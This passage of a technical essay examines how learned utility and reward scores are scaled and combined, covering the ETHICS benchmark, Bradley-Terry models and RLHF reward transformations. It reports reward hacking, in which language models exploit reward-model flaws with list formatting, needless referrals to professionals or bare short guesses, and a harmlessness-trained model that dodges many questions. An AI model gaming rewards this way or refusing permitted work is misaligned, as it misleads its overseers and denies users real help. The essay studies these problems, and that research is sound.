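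The first reason rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries. If someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does, and this function is unique up to an affine rescaling. Such choices give information about the relative sizes of differences in utility. For example, someone who prefers a sunny walk for certain to an even chance of a holiday or a missed bus must place the walk above the midpoint of the other two. The ETHICS workers ranked only outcomes that were certain, and such rankings fix a utility function only up to an arbitrary increasing function. The paper therefore claims that its utility scale is unique up to an affine rescaling when its data determine only the order of the outcomes.

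This matters little for the benchmark itself. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what language models know about ethics, which requires only the order of the scores, and they did not add scores across people. But they also suggested that a learned utility function could be used for optimization, and anyone who optimizes for more than one person this way has to add different people's scores.

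### The loss, step by step

The network first reads the more pleasant scenario, *s*₁, and outputs a score *U*(*s*₁). It reads the less pleasant one separately and outputs *U*(*s*₂). Subtracting the second score from the first gives a gap, *d*. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap into the probability that people would rank the pair this way round:

σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

The loss is −log σ(*d*), which is large when the model gives a low probability to the ranking the workers chose. The training algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this with other pairs.

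| Gap | Probability of the workers' ranking | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The values in the last column shrink but never reach zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the same behaviour in chatbot reward models, whose scores have no upper or lower limit and are hard to interpret. It also explains that developers tolerate this because steep differences in reward are useful when they later train a chatbot against the scores.

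Disagreement in the labels would stop the gap between the scores from widening. If a fraction *p* of judgments favoured *s*₁, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 1.1 for 75% agreement, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. With unanimous labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The ETHICS loss uses only the winning order, so it treats every pair as unanimous, whether the seven re-rankers split seven to nil or four to three.

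The gaps remain finite because training stops and because weight decay, a form of regularization, shrinks the network's weights a little at every step. Hendrycks and colleagues set the decay at 0.01. Stronger decay would have pulled the scores closer together.

If these settings only multiplied all the scores by the same number, they could not change a verdict. But the labels also do not determine the shape of the scale. If a model ranks every training pair correctly, any order-preserving rescaling of its scores does too. Multiplying the rescaled scores by a large enough number then brings the loss as close to zero as we like, and so below the original model's loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence for the original scale over the rescaled one. When a model ranks some training pairs wrongly, those mistakes add more to the loss as the gaps between scores grow, which limits the scale somewhat,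 but the limit depends on which pairs the model gets wrong.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Our example has four scenarios, from most to least pleasant: a holiday, a sunny walk, a missed bus and a broken wrist. Workers have compared each scenario only with its neighbours, and they all agree on which is more pleasant. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the network with four adjustable scores that start at zero. At each training step, every comparison raises the score of the more pleasant scenario and lowers the score of the other by the same amount, which is given in the last column of the table above.

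| Scenario | Score after 2 steps | Score after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.88 | 2.61 |
| Sunny walk | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Missed bus | −0.12 | −0.75 |
| Broken wrist | −0.88 | −2.61 |

Both sets of scores rank all six pairs correctly, so both are 100% accurate. Suppose action A gives Maya a holiday but makes Noor and Omar miss the bus, while action B gives all three a sunny walk. With the scores from step 2, A has the higher total, about 0.6 to 0.4, but with the scores from step 10, B has the higher total, about 2.3 to 1.1.

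The reversal is entirely due to when training stops. In the first step, the comparison with the holiday lowers the walk's score by the same amount that the comparison with the missed bus raises it, so the middle gap opens late. If training continues long enough, the three gaps become almost equal in proportion, because each is learned from one unanimous comparison. The gaps at either stage don't reflect how much better a walk is than a missed bus.

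Scores in a real network share the same weights, so the pattern is less regular, but equal accuracy is still a poor guide to which scores can be added. In the original experiments, GPT-3 and BERT-base, a small trained model, had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test (73.7% and 73.4%). GPT-3 rated scenarios from 1 to 10, imitating sample ratings that Hendrycks and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary", while BERT-base's scores had no limits. The models differed on the harder test, where BERT-base fell below chance, but their accuracies on the ordinary test give no reason to add up one model's scores and not the other's.

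The gaps between the published RoBERTa-large scores can be strange. Winning $100,000 scores 15.2, hearing that your mother will give you $10 today scores 6.3, and "My cup is half empty" scores −1.7. The gap between the cup and the $10 is therefore 8.0, nearly as large as the 8.9 between the $10 and the $100,000. Some of the order is wrong too. Winning $101,000 scores 14.9, slightly less than winning $100,000, which the researchers call absurd.

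### Scenarios that nobody compared

In many cases, the data do not determine even the order of the scores. Workers compared the sour apple with the detergent pod, and being diagnosed with cancer on one's birthday with being diagnosed on one's wedding day. If no chain of comparisons connects food with illness, we could add 50 to every food score without changing the gap in any training pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about reward models. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data do not ground any comparison between a poem and code.

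The ETHICS model gives sensible answers across many topics because the network already associates words such as "cancer" with misery from its earlier training on ordinary text. That knowledge may well be right, but it doesn't come from the rankings. This matters when scores are summed. A constant added to all of one person's scores cancels out when two actions are compared, but a constant added to all scores on a topic cancels only if the topic comes up equally often under both actions. If action A gives Maya a bad lunch and action B gives her a bad diagnosis, a shift in the food scores changes A's total but not B's.

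### What repeated judgments would fix

A good reply is that people are not perfectly consistent, and how often they choose one scenario over another contains more information than a single ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic result in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). If a single judge's choice probabilities across a rich enough set of options depend only on differences in score, they determine the scores up to an affine rescaling. Such a rescaling doesn't change how outcomes rank by total score, as long as each total covers the same people.

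Davidson and Marschak (1958) state his conditions in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. The main one, the quadruple condition, is that for any four options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, if the judge chooses *a* over *b* at least as often as *c* over *d*, then the judge also chooses *a* over *c* at least as often as *b* over *d*. Scores with the right property guarantee this, because *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*) rearranges to *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − *u*(*d*). The other conditions require the options to be plentiful and the probabilities to vary continuously. For instance, if one option beats *a* 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, some option must beat it 70% of the time.

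If a scenario loses to a holiday exactly as often as it beats a missed bus, its score must lie halfway between theirs. Finding the midpoint of each half in the same way gives the quarter points, and repeating this makes the scale as fine as we like. The method uses only the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't assume a logistic curve. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, writes the general model as *P*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)), where *u* represents the person's preferences and *f* describes the noise between preference and choice.

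The method can measure the sizes of utility differences only if the judge sometimes wavers, because a judge who never does gives only probabilities of 0 and 1. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli: equally often noticed differences are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Without that exception, someone who always takes six cents over five and always takes thousands of dollars over nothing would have the same utility gap for both choices, which Davidson and Marschak call absurd.

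ETHICS has the wrong data for this construction because the researchers looked for clear-cut cases and filtered out much of the disagreement that could have revealed a scale. Reward models for chatbots have a similar shortage of data. Whitfill and Slocum observe that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. A network can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs, so that the mix of labels across them acts like a probability. But those labels usually come from different people, and their disagreement doesn't necessarily measure how unsure any one of them was.

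### Telling apart is not the same as mattering

If the probabilities were available and satisfied all of Debreu's conditions, the resulting scale would measure how reliably people can tell two scenarios apart. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, argue that the mathematics can't establish whether it also measures how much the scenarios differ in welfare. The axioms cover only how often someone chooses one option over another, not how much more they prefer it, so the utility differences derived from the theorem have no meaning as strengths of preference.

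They also report a counterexample by the statistician L. J. Savage. A boy slightly favours a pony over an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle over the pony, but he always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If each slight preference is a 55% probability, the Bradley-Terry gaps are 0.2 each, which add up to 0.4 and imply that he would choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time. Similar things are easier to compare than very different ones, regardless of how much is at stake. Most ETHICS pairs compare similar things, but a moral decision about several people often requires comparing very different ones.

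Savage's example can be detected in the data because no set of scores can fit it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test, which is that scores can reproduce the log odds of a set of comparisons exactly if and only if the log odds around every closed loop add up to zero. But passing this test doesn't establish what the scores mean, because a habit of favouring familiar formats or concise answers can also satisfy the loop condition and become part of the fitted reward. Comparisons alone cannot separate such a habit from what people value.

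Another difficulty is that the same probabilities support more than one natural scale. In an older form of the Bradley-Terry model, each option has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines utility as the logarithm of strength, so a utility of 4 is a strength of about 55, and both describe exactly the same choices. Suppose two people have utilities of 1 and 6 under action A, and of 4 and 4 under action B. B has the higher total utility, 8 to 7, but A has the higher total strength, about 406 to 109. Strengths predict choices through their ratios, and Debreu's uniqueness holds only if we require scores to predict choices through their differences. Baccelli and Mongin call a scale that depends on such a requirement relatively cardinal, and say the same of von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

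They are more hopeful about a method that Patrick Suppes proposed with Muriel Winet in 1955, which asks people to compare changes. In its original example, a housewife with a toaster and a waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she values more. ETHICS workers could have answered such questions about walks and missed buses. Their answers would have directly compared the sizes of gains, though only one person's own gains.

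### The shape of the noise

With sparse data, the assumed noise curve mostly determines the sizes of the gaps between scores, which Debreu's rich set of options would otherwise determine. The main alternative to the logistic curve is the normal curve, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used in 1927. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats the two as special cases of one general model. The table shows the gap each curve gives for the same levels of agreement, taking the gap for 75% agreement as the unit.

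| Share of people who choose the better scenario | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree up to 90%, then separate. Suppose action A gives Maya an improvement that 99% of people recognize, while action B gives Noor and Omar each an improvement that 90% recognize. A wins by 4.18 to 4.00 with logistic noise, but B wins by 3.80 to 3.45 with normal noise.

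Data could in principle decide between the curves. If people choose *x* over *y* 90% of the time and *y* over *z* 90% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that they will choose *x* over *z* 98.8% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.5%. Telling these rates apart takes roughly a thousand judgments of the same pair. ETHICS had only seven re-rankings per pair. Even a unanimous vote among seven would happen about 5% of the time if the true probability were 65%, so the utility gap could be anything from about 0.6 upward on the usual logistic scale.

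One argument for the logistic curve is that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, it gives the most random set of probabilities that matches each option's average rate of winning, which makes it a natural default, much as the normal distribution is for measurement errors. That is a sound reason to use it for predicting choices, but not for deciding whether a 99% preference is worth more than two 90% preferences combined.

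### Running the test on such a model

The test needs a separate first-person description of each affected person's situation under each action, because an ETHICS-style model scores the narrator's situation. Hendrycks and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large a whole trolley problem as one scenario. Pulling the lever, which kills one person instead of three, scored −4.6, and not pulling it scored −7.9. They describe this result as in keeping with utilitarianism, but both scores are for the situation of the person at the lever. A utilitarian sum would also need a score for each of the four people on the tracks.

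Small changes in wording also affect the scores. "My cup is half full" scores 0.2, while the half-empty version scores −1.7. A sensible precaution is to write an odd number of paraphrases for each person and take the median score. The same paraphrase remains the median after the scores are rescaled, whereas averaging the paraphrases would make the result depend on the scale before the test began.

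The program then sorts the scores under each action and checks for rank dominance. Suppose action A wins Maya $100,000 and leaves Noor with her half-empty cup, while under action B each woman's mother promises her $10, Maya's for today and Noor's for tomorrow. The printed scores for Maya and Noor are 15.2 and −1.7 under A, and 6.3 and 6.0 under B. A has the higher total, 13.5 to 12.3, but its lower score is below B's lower score, so rescaling can reverse the verdict. Passing each score through the logistic function changes the totals to about 1.15 for A and 2.00 for B. Most people would still choose A, since they know that $100,000 matters more than a gloomy thought about a cup. The reversal shows that the order of the scores doesn't capture this difference in importance, and the raw gaps reflect it only weakly.

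Retraining the model gives a more realistic set of rescalings than a list of textbook functions. We can vary the random seed, the stopping time and the weight decay, and replace the logistic function in the loss with the normal cumulative distribution function. We can also use a hinge loss, which is zero once the better scenario's score is more than 1 above the other's, so training doesn't keep widening the gap on easy pairs. We then keep only the models that are about as accurate as the original on unseen pairs, total each option's scores under each model, and count how often the option with the highest total changes.

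Two trained models can pick different winners because their scales differ, but they will also disagree about some rankings. To separate these effects, we plot the new model's scores against the old one's for many scenarios and fit the best increasing curve. Applying that curve to the old scores changes only their scale. If this reverses the verdict, the shape of the scale is responsible. If the verdict changes only when we use the new model's own scores, the two models disagree about the order, which is a problem of accuracy that no choice of scale can fix. Hendrycks and colleagues reported only the best accuracy across their runs, so we don't know how much the shape of the scale varied from run to run.

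A verdict may fail the sorting check and still hold in every retrained model. In the holiday example, this would mean that all the retrained models put roughly the same distance between a walk and a missed bus. Such agreement is some evidence that the verdict isn't an accident of training. But models built from the same data and pretrained network can share a distortion. If they all learned each gap from a single unanimous comparison, they may agree on equal steps only for that reason.

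## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness rewards in language models

Developers sometimes rescale learned scores to get a different result. Chatbot answers should have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so developers often train a separate reward model for each and add the rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that applying any increasing function to a reward leaves its preference ranking unchanged. They asked which function developers should apply before adding the rewards.

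The sum here adds up scores for the qualities of one answer rather than welfare scores for different people, but the arithmetic is the same. Rescaling each quality's score with its own increasing function corresponds to rescaling each person's welfare separately, so one answer is sure to beat another only if it scores at least as high on every quality and higher on one. Rank dominance is not enough, because two networks trained on different judgments don't share a scale.

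The moral question does not carry over, because a developer can decide, as a choice about a product, that no amount of helpfulness makes up for a harmful answer, while utilitarianism already requires everyone's welfare to count equally. Wang and colleagues themselves contrast their goal of satisfying every property with Bakker and colleagues' work on combining many individuals' preferences.

### Deriving a function from an aim

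Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher rewards. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old probabilities of each answer. If *u* is the reward used in training and *γ* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

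(starting probability) × *e*^(*u*/*γ*).

The size of reward differences therefore matters even when there is only one reward. With *γ* = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other answers by about 2.7.

Wang and colleagues want the trained model to answer as the starting model would if we kept only its good answers. If people would judge a given answer to be good with probability *p*, then by Bayes' theorem its new probability is proportional to its starting probability times *p*. With *γ* = 1, this matches the formula above if *e*^*u* = *p*, so the right training reward is *u* = log *p*. For other values of *γ*, they raise *p* in this product to the power 1/*γ*, which leads to the same reward.

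The next step is to get *p* from a reward model. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is the logistic function σ of the difference in reward, so

*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref).

If there are several qualities, the aim is an answer that is good on all of them. Assuming that the judgments on different qualities are independent for any given prompt and answer, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

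*u* = log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₁,ref) + log σ(*r*₂ − *r*₂,ref) + …

Adding the transformed rewards thus ranks answers by their chance of being good on every count.

The independence assumption can determine which of two closely matched answers ranks higher. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being good on each of two counts, its probability of being good on both could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and is 0.49 under independence. A rival with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 narrowly loses under independence, at 0.475. But the rival would win if everyone who disliked the first answer on one count were satisfied with it on the other, because the first answer's probability would then be only 0.4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be settled from the separate rewards.

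The transformation is the negative of the Bradley-Terry training loss, with the reference answer as the losing option. The transformed reward rises with the raw reward at a rate equal to the probability that the answer loses to the reference, which is 0.88 when the answer is two points below the reference and 0.12 when it is two points above. The function therefore compresses high rewards and leaves low ones almost unchanged. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

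### Why the function needs a reference

The reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores would fit the training data equally well. Similarly, the ETHICS rankings don't determine how far to shift one topic's scores relative to another's if nobody compared the two topics.

The unknown constant in the rewards for a prompt doesn't affect comparisons of raw sums, because it raises the totals of all answers equally, but it does matter when the rewards pass through a nonlinear function. For example, if two answers have rewards of 0 and 2, the log-sigmoid function without a reference puts them 0.57 apart. Adding 5 to both rewards shrinks that gap to 0.006, so the difference between the answers would have almost no effect on training. Subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt cancels the constant,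 because both rewards contain it.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by replacing each reward with a win rate, the probability that a fresh answer from the language model to the same prompt would score lower. Win rates depend only on the order of the raw rewards, so applying any increasing function to those rewards leaves them unchanged, not just adding a constant. The sizes of the differences between win rates depend on the spread of the language model's answers, so a different language model would give a different scale.

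### A tie that the transformation breaks

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers. The first beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references each with probability 0.9. The second beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99, respectively. Measured from the references, the first answer's rewards are 2.20 and 2.20, and the second's are −0.20 and 4.60. Both pairs add up to 4.39, so training on the raw sum does not change the relative probability of the two answers.

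The chance of being good on both counts is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second. Training on the transformed sum with *γ* = 1 therefore favours the first by a factor of about 1.8. Other compressing functions would also favour the first answer, because the two totals are equal and its lower reward is higher than the second answer's.

If we raise the second answer's 0.99 to 0.995, the two methods rank the answers in opposite orders. The second answer's harmlessness reward rises to 5.29 and its raw total to 5.09, so the raw sum favours it by a factor of about 2. The transformed sum still favours the first answer by a factor of about 1.8. People would notice this change in one comparison out of 200, but it turns a tie on the raw scale into a clear win for the second answer.

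The result also depends on the references. Suppose that, in the original tie, we choose a harmlessness reference whose reward is 3 points higher. The first answer now beats it with probability 0.31 and the second with probability 0.83. The chances of being good on both counts become 0.28 and 0.37, so the second answer wins, although the raw totals still tie. If each of two answers is ahead on one quality, we can make either win by moving the references. With a very low reference, differences on that quality barely affect the result, while with a very high one they count almost in full. Wang and colleagues therefore use the references in place of weights.

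### The experiments of 2024

Wang and colleagues used public data from Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Each comparison contains the beginning of a conversation, two possible replies and a label for the one a person preferred. They trained two reward models on half the data, each a T5-base network with 220 million parameters. They used prompts from the other half to train the chatbot, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had first fine-tuned on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data.

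The researchers evaluated the results with two models: T5-XXL, a larger network trained on the same preferences but not used to train the chatbot, and a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared pairs of replies in both orders. For the combined task, a reply counted as a win if it scored above the fine-tuned model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with the best weight they found between 0.1 and 0.9.

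The transformed sum won more often than this baseline at every KL level. Wang and colleagues present these gains as curves, without listing percentages. The raw sum's win rate fell when the trained model had moved far from the starting model, a sign of reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model. In the single-reward experiments, models trained on raw rewards also more often formatted answers as lists and told people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. The transformation reduced the use of both shortcuts.

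In one experiment, the researchers sampled up to 191 answers to a prompt and returned the one with the highest combined reward, without training the chatbot on the rewards. If there were only one reward, applying an increasing function to it would not change which answer was returned. The sum of transformed rewards won more often here too, so its advantage came from how the rewards add up and not merely from more stable training.

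The evaluation favours the transformation in one respect, because the transformed sum rewards almost exactly what the evaluator measured. In this selection experiment, both references were estimates of the fine-tuned model's median, and an answer won by exceeding that median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment is good evidence that the transformation achieves its goal, but it doesn't test whether that goal is the right one. A developer who cared about the total amount of some measurable benefit would need a different evaluation.

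Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid function made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the function with a fixed reference of zero did worse than using the raw reward.

### Other aims and other functions

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid transformation on a single reward, with different data and Google's Gemma2-2B model. They wanted a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so they preferred to subtract each of several references from the reward, apply the logistic function to each difference, and average the results. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test prompts.

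| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Running minimum and maximum mapped to 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Plain logistic | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid function prevented the collapse but left the model slightly worse than the starting model. Mapping the running minimum and maximum to 0 and 1 worked far better, even though this is only an affine rescaling at any given moment. Multiplying rewards by a small number makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and Fu and colleagues also argue that bounded rewards make training more stable. A training result can therefore change with the scale for reasons unrelated to a reversal.

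Economics supplied another function. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their inspiration from the Inada conditions, which describe how much someone gains from more of a good such as bread. More bread always helps, but each extra piece helps less, the benefit of another piece approaches zero as bread becomes unlimited, and the first crumb is enormously valuable to someone who has none. Their Inada reward transformation has a threshold *τ*, a penalty factor *β* and a curvature *γ* (here not the strength of the KL penalty). In the version they chose, with *γ* = 1, it is

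log(*r* − *τ* + 1) if *r* is above *τ*, and *β*(*r* − *τ*) otherwise.

They set *τ* = 0 and *β* = 2, transformed only the harmlessness reward, and then added the raw helpfulness reward. Harmlessness rewards below the threshold count double, and gains above it count for less and less. The function is based on the Inada conditions but doesn't fully satisfy them, because its slope at low rewards is 2, not infinite.

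Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a Gemma 2B model on the same Anthropic data and used Gemma 2 27B to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the raw sum. Excluding ties, the transformed model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The judge declared ties in 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so counting ties, the transformed model won about 34% and lost about 11%.

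These results depend heavily on the settings. With *β* = 1, which removes the extra penalty, the win rate on harmlessness rose to 88%, but the rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because the model dodged so many questions. With *β* = 2 and no logarithm above the threshold, the two rates were 65% and 60%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues picked their settings by the average of the two win rates on a validation set. In the reported results, this average is 63.5% for their settings and 62.5% for the version without the logarithm. Counting ties as half a win reverses the order, with averages of 56.5% and 58% respectively.

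The paper's appendix contains a stronger reason for caution. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, the transformation is *r* − *τ*, so a threshold of −3 adds 3 to every reward. In theory, this can't change which trained model is best. Yet applying it to the helpfulness reward produced win rates of 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, the same as the main result. Any effect of this shift must come from the training process, either by chance or because the size of the rewards affects learning. Without repeated training runs, we can't say how much of the main result is due to the shape of the transformation.

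Compressing rewards can also lower average quality. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, compared ways of combining five rewards by looking at the top quarter of candidate replies under each. Critical failures made up 2.4% of these replies under a plain mean and none under the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as adding logarithms. But the plain mean's top replies scored slightly higher on strategy (0.325 against 0.313) and outcome (0.328 against 0.317). Which method is better depends on how bad a critical failure is compared with a small loss in typical quality.

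The scale of each reward matters less when the rewards are correlated, because the better answer then tends to score higher on all of them. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found little room to improve on a fixed sum of rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. It found larger gains over a fixed sum in mathematics, where the sum tended to favor improvements in format and length over accuracy.

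### When no shared rescaling helps

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that are either 0 or 1 in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a model got one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). When trained on the sum of the two rewards, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave bare guesses about nine tokens long. Of these, 20.7% were correct, compared with 50.3% when training rewarded correctness alone.

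The log-sigmoid transformation made no real difference, with 20.0% correct. Any transformation of a reward with only two possible values is affine, since a straight line passes through any two points. The transformed total was therefore an affine rescaling of the plain one, and the training algorithm standardizes rewards, which removes affine rescalings.

The rescaling test would not have caught this failure. When every score is 0 or 1, the answer with more 1s rank-dominates the other, so applying the same rescaling to both rewards never changes the verdict. A long correct answer and a short wrong one always tie at one point each, and training then drifts toward short answers because they are easier to produce. Li and colleagues got better results by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. This gives correctness priority over brevity, which no function applied equally to both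 rewards can do. Accuracy recovered to 43.8%, and answers were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone.

### The aim selects the scale

Given the references and the independence assumption, Wang and colleagues' derivation singles out one function by adding an aim to the preference data, but other aims lead to other functions. The table applies four of them to the example in which the raw and transformed sums disagree. In that example, the first answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and the second has 0.45 and 0.995. In the third column, *z* is the reward minus the reference.

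| What the developer wants | Quantity compared | Function to add up | First answer | Second answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total raw reward | Sum of rewards above the references | *z* | 4.39 | 5.09 | Second |
| Good on every count | Probability of both | log σ(*z*) | 0.81 | 0.45 | First |
| Good on as many counts as possible | Expected number of counts | σ(*z*) | 1.80 | 1.45 | First |
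| Good on at least one count | Probability of one or both | −log(1 − σ(*z*)) | 0.990 | 0.997 | Second |

The last aim might suit someone who asks for ideas and will keep any that are either useful or original. It leads to a function that stretches high rewards, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues recommend. All four rows use the same two reward models and the same references, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help us choose between the rows.

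In a product, it is acceptable for the function to depend on the developer's aim. The developer can state what a good answer is, choose the function that follows from that definition, and check the results with independent judges. But it would be wrong to present the resulting scale as something the preference data revealed.

To apply the same derivation to welfare, we would replace the qualities with people and the reference answer with a reference situation. Adding log-sigmoid scores would then rank actions by the chance that everyone's situation is better than the reference. For Ana and Ben, whose scores are 1 and 9 under action A and 4 and 5 under action B, a reference score of 5 favours B and a reference score of 10 favours A. Somebody would have to choose the reference, and a utilitarian would also have to explain why we should aim for the chance that everyone does well enough instead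 of total welfare. We can't use total welfare to choose a function in the same way, because it requires a scale on which differences in welfare already have meaning.

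## Preferences pooled from many people

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores to all the comparisons. If some people care more than others about which option is chosen, the option with the higher fitted score can have the lower average utility.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer *z* by 5. On average, *z* is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 units. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group pick *y* with probability σ(2), or 88.1%, and people in the second group with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%. Overall, *y* wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 53.1% of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts *y* ahead by about 0.12.

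Collecting more comparisons would only measure *y*'s 53.1% win rate more precisely. Stronger preferences in the minority would barely change that rate. If the minority preferred *z* by 50 units instead of 5, *z* would be better by 18.8 units on average, but *y* would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

The rescaling test can't detect this error because the pooled model has only one score for each answer, and increasing functions never change the order of two numbers. The harmful compression happens earlier, when the logistic curve turns each person's utility difference into a probability between 0 and 1 and pooling averages those probabilities.

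### Why the curve has to be straight

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the general result. A link function converts the difference between a person's utilities for two options into the probability that they choose one over the other. Unless this function is linear, pooled comparisons can't reliably identify the option with the highest average utility, even with only two options and unlimited data.

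A linear link would solve the problem because averaging a linear function's outputs gives its output at the average input. Suppose people chose *y* with probability 1/2 + *d*/20, where *d* is how much they prefer it to the alternative. The majority would pick *y* 60% of the time and the minority 25%, so *y* would win 46% of comparisons. This equals 1/2 − 0.8/20, so the average difference of −0.8 can be recovered from the win rate. But a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so a link can be linear only if utility differences are bounded, here at 10 units in either direction.

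With a curved link, two populations can produce the same win rates even though a different answer is better on average in each. Suppose that in the first population, 56.4% of people prefer *y* by 2 and 43.6% prefer *z* by 5. Under the logistic link, each answer wins half the comparisons, but *z* is better by about 1.05 units on average. If the second population is the same with *y* and *z* swapped, each answer still wins half the comparisons, but *y* is better by about 1.05 units. A method that uses only the win rate gives the same result for both populations, so it can't be right about both.

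A single judge who sometimes wavers doesn't pose this problem, because a rate of 88.1% over many repeated choices converts back into a difference of 2. We could convert each person's rate this way and then average the differences. But pooling averages the rates before they are converted, and we can't recover the individual rates from that average.

Even the claim that *z* is better on average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. The minority's 5 units measure how consistently they choose *z*. If they are just more decisive, they may have no more at stake than the majority.

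### What the pooled score measures

With more than two answers, the pooled fit ranks them by an old voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each answer. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by actual win rate.

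The ranking therefore depends on which rivals the developer includes. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order *y*, *z*, *w*, 40% rank them *z*, *w*, *y*, and everyone chooses accordingly. Without *w*, *y* beats *z* by 60% to 40%. Adding *w*, which nobody ranks first, puts *z* ahead of *y*. Everybody prefers *z* to *w*, so *z* wins an average of 70% against its two rivals, while *y* still wins 60%.

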